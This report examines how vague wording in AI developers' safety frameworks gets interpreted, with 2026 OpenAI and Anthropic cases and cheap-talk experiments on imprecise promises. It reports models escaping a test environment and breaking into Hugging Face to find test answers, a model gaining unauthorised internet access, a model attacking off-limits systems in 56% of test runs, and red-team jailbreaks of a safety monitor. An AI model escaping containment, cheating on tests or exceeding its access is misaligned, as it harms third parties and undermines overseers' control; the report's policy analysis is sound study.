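The framework's table of thresholds has one column for risks and another for safeguards. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, in a passage about autonomous models that might get past the company's own controls. OpenAI's reading treats the safeguards as a response to that particular risk. That reading is possible, since a misaligned model is less dangerous if it can't act alone for long.

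Calvin's reading fits the document better. In a separate table, the row on long-range autonomy already lists a misalignment report as the potential response when a model is High or Critical in any category. If the cyber row covered only autonomous models, it would add little, and it would be odd for OpenAI to repeat the condition for cyber models but not for biological ones. On Calvin's reading, the cyber row extends the protection to models that aren't autonomous. OpenAI could answer that the separate table lists only "potential" responses and that the cyber row makes one of them firm.

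Calvin and OpenAI disagreed about an ambiguous statement in the 2025 framework. Even if everyone agreed that a model was High in cyber capability and had no long-range autonomy, the safeguards would be required under Calvin's reading but not under OpenAI's. One more sentence in the framework would have made clear which reading was correct.

But OpenAI's reading depends on a vague condition, long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for this and relied on tests of related skills. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model from the company had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the new model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

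OpenAI also set the burden of proof differently for the two capabilities. It treated the model as High on one because it couldn't rule that level out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it hadn't yet seen evidence of any. If it had also assumed autonomy unless it could rule it out, the model would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading.

The narrower reading was also easier for OpenAI to satisfy. The company was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this wouldn't have been adequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment. A company that had always intended the narrower meaning would have given the same explanation, so this isn't proof of bad faith. But as the Midas Project pointed out, OpenAI could have clarified the rule before it released the model.

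The complaint mattered legally because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it complied. The California Attorney General's office declined to say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a developer choose its own plan and change it as needed. On that view, OpenAI could have avoided the accusation by amending its framework first.

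In the legal compliance document published three months later, OpenAI explains that the voluntary framework also covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements. This may make it harder for critics to argue that violating the framework also violates the law.

### What OpenAI accepted as "sufficiently minimized"

The same release gives some idea of how much risk OpenAI will accept under the phrase "sufficiently minimize". Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get a model to give forbidden answers. They found six complete and fourteen partial universal jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop one that succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

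OpenAI concluded that the testers' findings shouldn't delay the release, and that the remaining risk was "sufficiently minimized". Its main reasons were that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it expected to detect people who used them, and that it could fix publicly reported ones quickly. The testers' results don't measure the whole system, because the monitor was only one of several layers of protection and the testers had worked with earlier models. But the results show that OpenAI didn't take "sufficiently minimized" to mean that no known attack could succeed.

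OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the more capable model the company was preparing to release in September, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests. GPT‑5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, refused 59%. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards also sufficiently minimized the risk. The company therefore seems to want stronger protection for a more dangerous model, but its framework doesn't commit it to either refusal rate.

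### Whether a model had already reached Critical

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT‑5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking.

Several critics thought this met the definition of Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). Calvin wrote that it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria. Johnston said a plain reading of the framework would place both models at Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

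Johnston conceded that the wording left room for dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear whether the flaws in this case included the most serious kinds.

But that phrase applies to only one of the two conditions, and meeting either is enough. The other condition doesn't mention severity. It requires that the model can devise and carry out a "novel" strategy for attacking "hardened" targets when given only a general goal. The July models had worked for days without human direction and had chosen a target outside their test. It is unclear whether their strategy was novel enough and the target hardened enough. Both words are vague, so people who agreed on every detail of the attack could still disagree about the classification.

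In August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", at the High level. It didn't name the unreleased model or explain how the July attack fell short of the definition of Critical, so outsiders had no way to check its reasoning.

The incident also revived the argument about misalignment safeguards. Johnston pointed out that the models had now clearly shown long-range autonomy, so even OpenAI's narrower reading would require safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and the training runs it considered riskiest. The July models were taking a test, and the framework doesn't make clear whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment".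 OpenAI could therefore argue that the clause didn't apply, even though it was meant to address this danger.

### Astra and the promise to halt

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, which had played no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its models because of cyber risks.

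The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI paused only the activities that didn't yet meet its new security requirements, though a reader could reasonably have expected all work on Astra to stop. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements, but a significant number of other tasks were still on hold.

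This partial pause doesn't clearly break the promise. OpenAI hadn't yet decided that Astra was Critical, and it published a list of stricter controls on the day it announced its concern. If that list counts as specifying the safeguards, the halt could have ended as soon as it began. OpenAI did more than this narrow reading required, because it kept tasks on hold until they met the new requirements. But it paused only some of the work, which is less than the word "halt" suggests.

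OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and said in the same post that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The main restrictions on development had ended before the label formally applied, although OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

The timing may have made the Critical label easier for OpenAI to accept. If the company had classified Astra as Critical on 7 August, its promise to halt would have applied at once. By September it had finished much of the required work and was preparing to release the model with restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

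OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, even though the vague wording left room to argue otherwise. It reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and had turned them into working attacks. To keep the model at High, OpenAI could have argued that two kinds of software aren't "many" systems, or that the results didn't cover "all severity levels", a phrase it left out of its summary of the threshold. This is some evidence against the view that a developer will always interpret a vague threshold in whatever way burdens it least.

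Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, so they give little warning about a less capable model that is more inclined to ignore its limits. In an OpenAI test based on the July incident, GPT‑5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra, which had the more serious classification, never did.

### Clear promises that developers withdrew

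Anthropic's first framework made a fairly clear general promise to pause, but Axios reports that the company rolled it back in February 2026. The company argued that one developer pausing while others continued without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe".

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. It already had competitors then, and Painter describes a similar escape clause in METR's early proposal for such policies. A company might have left the exception out because it expected other developers to make the same promise, because it hadn't thought the problem through, or because it wanted the reputation that came with an unconditional promise while a pause seemed unlikely. Outsiders can't tell from the text which explanation is right.

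OpenAI had withdrawn a relatively clear promise the year before, when it dropped its "medium" risk limit for releases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps. The earlier rule took safeguards into account, so it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the release of Astra. But it would have required OpenAI to claim publicly that Astra's remaining risk was no higher than medium, while the newer rule only required the company to judge that the risk was sufficiently minimized.

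Clear wording doesn't make a promise binding if the developer can change it without penalty, but readers could at least see Anthropic's change and read the company's reasons. They didn't learn that OpenAI intended a narrower rule until it released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a model to which the rule mattered.

Advance notice is most useful to people who can still change their plans. An announcement in February 2026 could have informed a legislator deciding whether to regulate, but it would have been of little use to a customer who had signed a three-year contract in 2025 partly because of Anthropic's promise. Both would also have to consider that a company is most likely to withdraw a promise when keeping it starts to look burdensome.

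Anthropic still delayed a model after the withdrawal. In November 2026 it postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

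Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay only when it has clear evidence of a significant lead. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, so this commitment may not have applied. Anthropic still waited, even though it had given up its general promise to do so. Anyone who treated the February change as a forecast of the company's behaviour would have been too pessimistic, at least about a delay of this length.

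### Whether frameworks or incidents caused the pauses

| When in 2026 | What the company delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The incident and early evidence about Astra |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Astra might be Critical |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Need for more evidence of alignment and better safeguards |
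| From 20 September | OpenAI: 11 days of training and testing its most capable models | A new security incident |
| By 18 November | OpenAI: release of GPT‑6.1 Astra | More time to meet safety standards |
| November to January | Anthropic: at least six weeks before pre-training its next model | A higher standard of alignment and security |

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, probably began because of the July incident. When OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, it gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons. But if the two weeks were over by then, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the pause had begun by 4 August, before OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI also wrote that it had restricted some uses of its models immediately after the incident, before its announcement about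 Astra.

The framework had a clearer effect on what happened next. By August OpenAI required its new monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools. After deciding that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also imposed its strictest security rules on work with Astra, and gave the model's possible Critical status as the reason. These extra restrictions are the best evidence that a capability threshold changed OpenAI's conduct, because it introduced them for the model that might have reached the threshold.

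OpenAI might have restricted Astra even without its framework, because it had just seen less closely guarded models attack another company, and Astra was better at finding security flaws. The framework may still have helped OpenAI act faster, since staff didn't have to argue from scratch that a more dangerous model needed more protection. Testing this would require records of the company's internal discussions.

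The September pause seems to have had little to do with capability thresholds. According to the Chinese outlet IT Home (2026), a model in training had gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Astra had been classified as Critical for almost three weeks by then, and training had continued under the new safeguards until the incident.

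RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI later cited this pause when it argued for common industry standards. The competitive loss was probably real, but the company didn't have to show how much it had lost in those 11 days. Continuing could have hurt it too, since another incident might have led to lawsuits or government intervention.

The decision to hold back GPT‑6.1 Astra is harder to attribute to a particular threshold or clause, because OpenAI doesn't identify one as the reason. The original Astra was already Critical, so its successor presumably needed Critical safeguards too. In explaining the decision, OpenAI mentioned newer requirements such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. By then, its standards included practices it had introduced after the July incident.

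Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's position that its August changes were part of a wider tightening of standards as its models improved, not only a reaction to events. That is plausible, since the July incident and the concern about Astra both followed from rapid progress in cyber capability. But OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". If OpenAI had been following an adequate plan, it wouldn't have needed to go beyond it so soon after its models reached the plan's highest level.

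Anthropic's delay is the only one in the table that the developer explicitly said was not prompted by an incident. Amodei wrote that no credible concern about one had prompted it either. The company told investors in November that its AI research had reached the threshold for doubling the pace of progress, so its framework may have played a part. However, in explaining the delay, Amodei referred to a new standard the company had recently decided to require and didn't mention the threshold.

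These pauses give outsiders some evidence of each company's resolve, but mostly of its willingness to accept short delays. OpenAI accepted delays of 11 days and two weeks, and Anthropic planned one of at least six weeks. In each case, the company resumed work, or expected to, once it had improved its safeguards. Neither has shown publicly what it would do if the safeguards took a year to develop and a competitor was about to release a similar model.

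### Scores for keeping earlier promises

These cases come from only two companies, and journalists and campaigners are more likely to notice apparent failures than kept promises. The study by Wang and colleagues is less selective because it scored companies on the same set of White House commitments. OpenAI had the highest score.

That result can be consistent with the disputes over OpenAI's conduct in 2026. The study came out before those disputes, and the White House commitments were broader than the framework clauses at issue here. A company could do well on promises to test models and share information but still interpret its own thresholds generously.

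Openness also affects both kinds of evidence. OpenAI's critics in the GPT‑5.3‑Codex case relied heavily on the company's own published framework and system card, including its admission that it had no robust test of autonomy. A developer that published neither document would have scored worse in a study of this kind, but the Midas Project would have had much less to accuse it of.

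## Whether imprecise statements change outsiders' beliefs

A business customer choosing between AI developers can't wait years to see which ones keep their promises, so it has to decide now how much weight to give a sentence in a safety framework. Probability theory can show whether, and by how much, the sentence should change a rational reader's beliefs. Experiments can test whether real people respond that way, and economists have run cheap-talk games in laboratories since at least the 1990s.

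### What a rational reader should infer

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is resolute, meaning that it would delay a risky release. The developer writes in its framework that it will take "appropriate measures" before releasing a dangerous model. Suppose also that 90% of resolute developers and 60% of irresolute ones would write this. Among 100 developers of each kind, 90 resolute and 60 irresolute ones would write it, so the customer should raise the probability that this developer is resolute to 90/150, or 60%.

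A firm pledge, such as a promise to hold the model back for up to six months, should change the customer's beliefs more if irresolute developers tend to avoid making one. The table uses assumed pledge rates of 70% for resolute developers and 20% for irresolute ones.

| Statement | Resolute developers who make it | Irresolute developers who make it | Belief if it is present | Belief if it is absent |
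|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose statement | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Firm pledge | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |
| Statement everyone makes | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |

A reader multiplies their prior odds by the ratio between the two percentages, which is 1.5 for the loose statement and 3.5 for the firm pledge. A sceptic who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, and should move to 27% after the loose statement and 47% after the firm pledge.

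If every developer makes a statement, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing from it, however reassuring it sounds. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so readers learn little about a developer covered by the law from the fact that it has one. They may still learn something from what the developer chose to put in it.

Outsiders learn more from the absence of a loose statement than from its presence. Three-quarters of developers make one, so readers learn little from seeing it, but a developer that omits something so easy to say is probably irresolute. The absence of a firm pledge is also evidence, but it is easier to overlook because nothing on the page draws attention to it.

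A small change in belief may not affect what anyone does. If the customer will sign a contract only when it is at least 70% sure that the developer is resolute, it will sign after the firm pledge but not after the loose statement. The loose statement could be enough for a customer that needs to be only 55% sure.

Several loose statements in one framework are less convincing than a firm pledge, because the same few people probably wrote them all, on the same legal advice. Suppose a framework contains five such statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If every developer that writes one of them writes all of them, the five together should raise the customer's belief from 50% to 60%, the same as one would alone. If they were independent pieces of evidence, they would raise it to 88%.

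These percentages aren't fixed. If 70% of irresolute developers copied the firm pledge to improve their standing, it would be worthless as evidence.

Nobody knows how often resolute and irresolute AI developers make the loose statement. If there were six companies of each type, and the rates were 90% and 60%, about five resolute companies and four irresolute ones would make it. A difference of one company could easily be due to chance, even if outsiders knew which companies were resolute.

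### Why a change of wording may say more

Developers' wording also differs for reasons unrelated to resolve. One may have cautious lawyers, and another may write all its policies in broad terms. These differences make it harder for a reader to infer resolve by comparing two companies' frameworks. They matter less in a comparison of two versions of the same company's framework, because its lawyers and house style may not have changed.

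Suppose a developer has made the firm pledge, so the customer is 78% sure it is resolute. Among developers that made the pledge, 5% of the resolute ones and 30% of the irresolute ones withdraw it in any year. If this developer withdraws, the customer's belief should fall to 37%. If it doesn't, the belief should rise to 83%.

The withdrawal lowers the customer's estimate by 41 percentage points, more than the 28 points by which the pledge raised it. But the size of the drop depends on why developers withdraw. If a new law led lawyers at every company to advise against firm pledges, and 30% of both kinds of developer withdrew, the customer's estimate should stay at 78%. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause soon after California's law took effect, and the law may or may not have been the reason.

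A developer's conduct can then outweigh its change of wording. Suppose that after withdrawing the pledge, the developer delays a model for six weeks, which 60% of resolute developers and 20% of irresolute ones would have done in its position. The customer's estimate of the probability that the developer is resolute should go back up from 37% to 64%.

### What people reveal in cheap-talk experiments

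The cheap-talk model is hard to test on real companies because researchers can't observe how far a sender's interests differ from a receiver's. In a laboratory, they can set that difference themselves.

An early test, *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995), found that messages became less informative as the two players' interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. The receiver's action also matched the state less often. This second effect was weak between neighbouring levels of disagreement and much stronger between levels further apart.

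The experiment used only four states and four actions, which made trust hard to detect. Receivers who ignored all messages would do equally well whether they chose 2 or 3. A receiver who chose 2 on hearing "2" and 3 on hearing "3" might therefore have trusted the sender or just used the message to break a tie.

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) designed a game that avoids this problem. The sender sees a number, which is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sends a message about it. The receiver then picks an action from 1 to 9 and earns more the closer the action is to the number. The sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount, called the bias.

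With a bias of 0.5, the sender can be completely honest in equilibrium. With a bias of 2, the sender can reveal only whether the number is 1 or something higher. With a bias of 4, only babbling is possible, and the receiver always chooses 5.

As in the earlier experiment, people conveyed less information when the bias was larger. But they conveyed more than the theory allows, which economists call overcommunication. Even with a bias of 4, messages were related to the true number, and receivers' actions were related to the messages.

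Under babbling, when senders said "5", the true number would average 5. In the experiment it averaged 3.25. The number was 1 in 44% of these cases and 5 in 29%. A sender who saw 1 wanted the receiver to choose 5 and could say "5", while a sender who said "5" after seeing 5 might be telling the truth.

A receiver would choose 5 whether they believed the message or ignored it, and would earn about 70 points on average under the game's payoff formula. Only a receiver who understood how senders behaved would benefit from the message, by choosing 3 and earning about 80.

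### Why senders reveal too much and receivers believe too much

Cai and Wang explain these results by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe them. Slightly more sophisticated senders expect to be believed, so they name the action they want. Receivers at that level expect this exaggeration and correct for it. At the next level, senders exaggerate more because they expect this correction.

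About three-quarters of the participants consistently fitted one of these types. The data also matched fairly well with a second explanation, in which people correctly predict how others will behave but make mistakes in choosing their own best response. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that people depart from the equilibrium than it is for any one explanation of why they do.

In both accounts, the receiver can't be sure what a statement means because different senders use the same words differently. If some developers state the true length of delay they would accept and others add 1.2 months, as in the earlier example, a promise of 6 months could come from a developer that would wait 6 months or from one that would wait 4.8. A customer who always believes the promise will overestimate how long the second developer would wait, while one who always subtracts 1.2 months will underestimate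 how long the first would.

Even so, senders' and receivers' average payoffs were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. Cai and Wang attribute this to mismatches between types, which raised payoffs in some rounds and lowered them in others. A group of readers could therefore do about as well as theory predicts even if many of them trusted too much or too little.

Overcommunication doesn't seem to come only from inexperience. Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds. Overcommunication also persisted when senders had only unreliable information about the number, which led the researchers to doubt that receivers were simply deferring to an expert. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants in both five-state and three-state games.

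### When senders can write whatever they like

In most of these experiments, senders choose from a list of numbers, whereas a developer writes its framework in ordinary language. Asking for a number might push people to exaggerate, because they can't easily use one to say something true but incomplete. Minozzi and Woon (2025) tested this in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* by giving some senders a slider and others an empty text box.

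The experiment had 74 participants, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. The hidden number lay between −100 and 100, and the sender wanted the receiver's action to be 80 above that number in the first 15 rounds and 40 above it in the next 15. On the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier, these are biases of 0.4 and 0.2. Only babbling is possible with the larger bias. With the smaller one, the sender can reveal whether the number is in the lowest tenth of the range.

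The receiver's action followed the hidden number more closely with free text than with numbers (a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.47). The receiver missed the number by 39.0 on average with text and by 43.6 with the slider. The average miss would have been about 45.5 if everyone had played the most informative equilibrium, so receivers did a little better than the theory predicts with numbers and noticeably better with text. The researchers had expected text to bring behaviour closer to the theory's predictions.

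Senders gained more from the text box than receivers did. When the bias was large, senders who could write freely earned about $1.16 more in the round that determined their pay, while the receivers' gain was small enough to be chance. Receivers may therefore understand a message better without the sender losing anything. This can happen when the two avoid actions that are bad for both, such as an action below the true number when the sender wants one above it.

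Minozzi and Woon also reviewed 25 years of such experiments. They found good support for the prediction that people convey less when their interests diverge, but little or no support for the prediction that senders divide the possible states into intervals and reveal only which interval the truth is in. Senders seem instead to exaggerate by adding to the true number.

This weakens the cheap-talk explanation of safety frameworks. If developers behaved like these senders, we would expect an impatient developer to claim a longer delay than it intended, rather than make an imprecise promise that also covered more patient companies. The intervals may still emerge among professionals who deal with each other for years, but these experiments give no reason to expect them. Other experiments offer a simpler reason for imprecise wording, which is that many people dislike telling an outright lie.

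### Imprecision as a substitute for lying

Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, studied this with 96 people at Tilburg University. In each round, a leader and a follower decided whether to contribute to a joint project of low, medium or high value. Only the leader knew the value. The follower saw whether the leader had contributed. In two of the three versions of the game, the follower also received a message about the value.

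If a project's value was high, each player did best by contributing, whatever the other did. If the value was medium, each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did. But a follower who held back after the leader had contributed earned 100, so a leader with a medium-value project wanted the follower to think the value might be high.

In one version, leaders had to name a single value. When the true value was medium, they claimed it was high 63% of the time. In another, they could also name several values or leave the message blank. The share claiming a high value then fell to 28%, and about 40% sent an imprecise or blank message.

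Serra-Garcia and colleagues call these messages vague, but "medium or high" has a sharp boundary, so it is coarse rather than vague as this report uses the terms. Their result shows that people will use a coarse statement or silence to avoid lying, but it doesn't show how people use a vague word like "meaningful".

This tactic could fool a careful follower only if leaders with high-value projects sent the same imprecise messages, but 78% of them stated the value exactly. Imprecision was therefore a sign of a less valuable project. Among leaders who contributed and left the message blank, 37% had a high-value project, compared with about 55% of all contributing leaders in that version.

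The leader's message seemed to have little effect on the followers. After the leader had contributed, they contributed 87% of the time if the message claimed a high value, 79% if it was blank and 71% if it said "medium or high". The researchers conclude that followers responded to the leader's actions rather than the messages.

Followers made no mistake by contributing after a blank message, since the researchers calculated that doing so was still very slightly profitable for a selfish follower. Contributing after "medium or high" was a mistake on average, but followers did this in only about 15 of 336 pairings. Each version of the experiment also had only four independent groups of participants, so the statistical tests could have missed a real difference in how followers responded.

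Followers' response to exact messages was a clearer failure. When leaders could send only exact messages, followers contributed 33% of the time after a contributing leader admitted that the value was medium. When leaders could also send imprecise messages, the rate was 74%. Some followers may have wanted to repay the leader's contribution, but they had that motive in both versions. The researchers suggest that followers were less attentive to messages when there were more kinds of them. If readers of safety frameworks react the same way, a developer's one exact admission among many loose statements may get little response.

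The experiment suggests that developers might write imprecisely without carefully calculating the effect on readers. An employee who doubts that the company would wait six months may be uncomfortable writing that it will, but not mind writing that it will take "appropriate" time. The vaguer wording sounds responsible and lets the employee avoid saying something false. Resolute developers would have less need for it, so readers should take it as a mildly bad sign.

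### When imprecise messages make exact ones more reliable

In *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, Wood (2022) found that receivers were better off when senders could be vague than when they had to be exact. In the game, which had 42 participants, the sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and wanted the receiver to choose an action two higher. With this much bias, rational and purely selfish players could convey nothing.

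In some rounds, senders could use only exact messages, such as "the state is 3". In others, they could also use three imprecise ones: "1, 2, or 3", "2, 3, or 4" and "3, 4, or 5". When senders had these options, 45% of their messages were imprecise, and 57% of those were true. When they had only exact messages, 15% told the truth about a state below 5.

Exact messages became more accurate when senders could also send imprecise ones, because fewer senders used exact messages to lie. With only exact messages available, "5" made up 51% of all messages, and the true number behind it averaged 3.28. With imprecise messages also available, "5" made up 34% of all messages, and the average true number behind it rose to 3.58.

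The change was larger for the message "4". With imprecise options, the true number behind a "4" averaged 3.36. When only exact messages were available, it averaged 2.53, below the overall average of 3, because senders with high numbers usually said "5". A receiver who took "4" as good news in that case would have been misled. A reader of safety frameworks could make a similar mistake by judging a fairly strong promise on its own, without asking why the developer didn't make the stronger promise that its competitors made.

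Wood's results are also evidence on whether people change their beliefs by the right amount. Before any message, a receiver should expect a number of 3. When only exact messages were available, hearing "5" should have raised that expectation by 0.28, but receivers' actions averaged 3.47, an increase of 0.47. When imprecise messages were also available, hearing "5" should have raised it by 0.58, but actions rose by 0.79. Receivers were too trusting in both cases, but the excess was proportionally smaller when the message was more accurate.

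This comparison is rough, since an action isn't a direct report of a belief and some choices were careless. But Wood also found that receivers chose actions that were, on average, higher than those that would have earned them the most.

Honesty explains only part of the improvement. Wood estimated that about a quarter of participants disliked lying moderately, enough to prefer a true but misleading message to a lie, but not enough to tell the exact truth when it cost them more. Senders who cared little about honesty also chose imprecise messages when the number was low, because they expected those messages to arouse less suspicion. Receivers also became more trusting, partly because the extra options made the game harder to think through.

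### When imprecise messages mislead

The result reverses when senders can't lie. Deversi and colleagues studied games in which statements had to be true but could be imprecise. Senders used imprecise statements to fool naive receivers, who didn't think strategically. When the experimenters required exact statements, more senders stayed silent, and their silence also misled naive receivers. But overall, receivers learned more, and the naive ones were better off.

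The two results are compatible. In Wood's game, a sender who wants to mislead can tell an exact lie, and imprecise messages give some senders a less harmful alternative. When lies are impossible, a sender can mislead only by being imprecise or staying silent, so a ban on imprecision leaves silence as the only way to mislead.

The effect of laws that demand more exact safety frameworks may depend on whether outsiders can check the statements. If they can, as with a claim about a model's score on a named test, the developer is much like a sender who can't lie, and requiring exact figures should help readers. A promise to wait up to six months is closer to Wood's game, because nobody can check it until the occasion arises. Requiring a number there might produce more false numbers and make the honest ones harder to recognise.

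Other disclosure experiments suggest that people also learn too little from silence. Wood cites one in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the less favourable, and receivers weren't suspicious enough when they heard nothing. In the example of the firm pledge, a reader who made this mistake would raise their belief that a developer is resolute to 78% on finding the pledge, but leave it near 50% on not finding it, when it should fall to 27%. This reader's average belief across all developers would be about 63%, although only half are resolute. Readers can therefore overestimate developers as a group without overreacting to any particular statement.

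### Words without a sharp boundary

Few of these experiments involve vague statements in the strict sense, since a message like "1, 2, or 3" is only coarse.

Serra-Garcia and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Marina Agranov and Andrew Schotter that compared words such as "high" with statements such as "between 0 and 2". Players did about equally well with either when there were only a few vague words to choose from, but they did worse when there were many. If the experiment is a guide, readers may struggle to rank near-synonyms such as "material" and "substantial" in OpenAI's tiers.

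People can also interpret a word whose meaning shifts with the situation, at least when nobody wants to mislead them. Lim and Wu had two speakers report in turn to a listener, as in their hiring-committee example. Participants tended to adopt the shifting meaning, more often when it brought a larger benefit and the game was simpler. A developer's own safety team might learn to use "meaningful" this way. Outsiders have less chance to learn this, since they seldom see the circumstances behind a decision and can't assume the developer wants them to understand it.

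### From laboratory games to safety frameworks

Participants in these experiments were mostly students playing for small sums; Minozzi and Woon's participants earned about $21 on average. A legislator's adviser or a large customer has more at stake and more time to study the text, which should make them more careful. But their task is also harder, because they have to guess how far the developer's interests differ from their own, while receivers in the laboratory know this exactly.

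Laboratory receivers also get quick feedback. Minozzi and Woon showed players the results after every round, and Serra-Garcia and colleagues kept a record of past rounds on each player's screen. Readers of safety frameworks get far fewer chances to correct excessive trust, but they have help that the students lacked, because journalists and watchdog groups examine the frameworks on the public's behalf.

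Wood also reviews evidence from outside the laboratory, including a study of how contestants on a television game show talked about their intentions. Statements about intentions are closer to a developer's promise than statements about a hidden number are. Wood reports that in this study and in several laboratory games of other kinds, people preferred imprecise statements to outright lies, and listeners trusted the imprecise statements too much.

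The dispute over GPT‑5.3‑Codex gives a little evidence of how people read the frameworks themselves. Nathan Calvin apparently read OpenAI's clause on misalignment safeguards literally, much like the trusting receivers in the experiments. But as a critic of the company, he also had reason to insist on the stricter reading.

Share prices would be hard to interpret. When Anthropic told investors that its AI research had reached one of its thresholds, it also told them that its models were improving faster. A rise in its share price could mean that investors trusted its safeguards, expected higher revenue or doubted that the safeguards would cause much delay.

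A randomised survey could separate the effect of wording from that of such news. Researchers could ask legislative staff how likely a developer would be to delay a risky model by three months. They could then show some staff a framework with a vague clause, others the same framework with a firm pledge, and a control group the framework with neither, and ask again. The control group's answers would show whether readers notice what is missing.

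Suppose that everyone starts at 50%, and that readers of the loose clause move to 68% while readers of the firm pledge move to 70%. The survey would show that both statements affect beliefs and that readers barely distinguish between them. Under the rates in the earlier example, the correct figures are 60% and 78%, so readers trust the loose clause too much and the firm pledge too little. For real developers, researchers would have to estimate these figures from a handful of companies whose resolve nobody has measured. They could therefore establish that readers respond to the wording long before they could say whether readers respond by the right amount.
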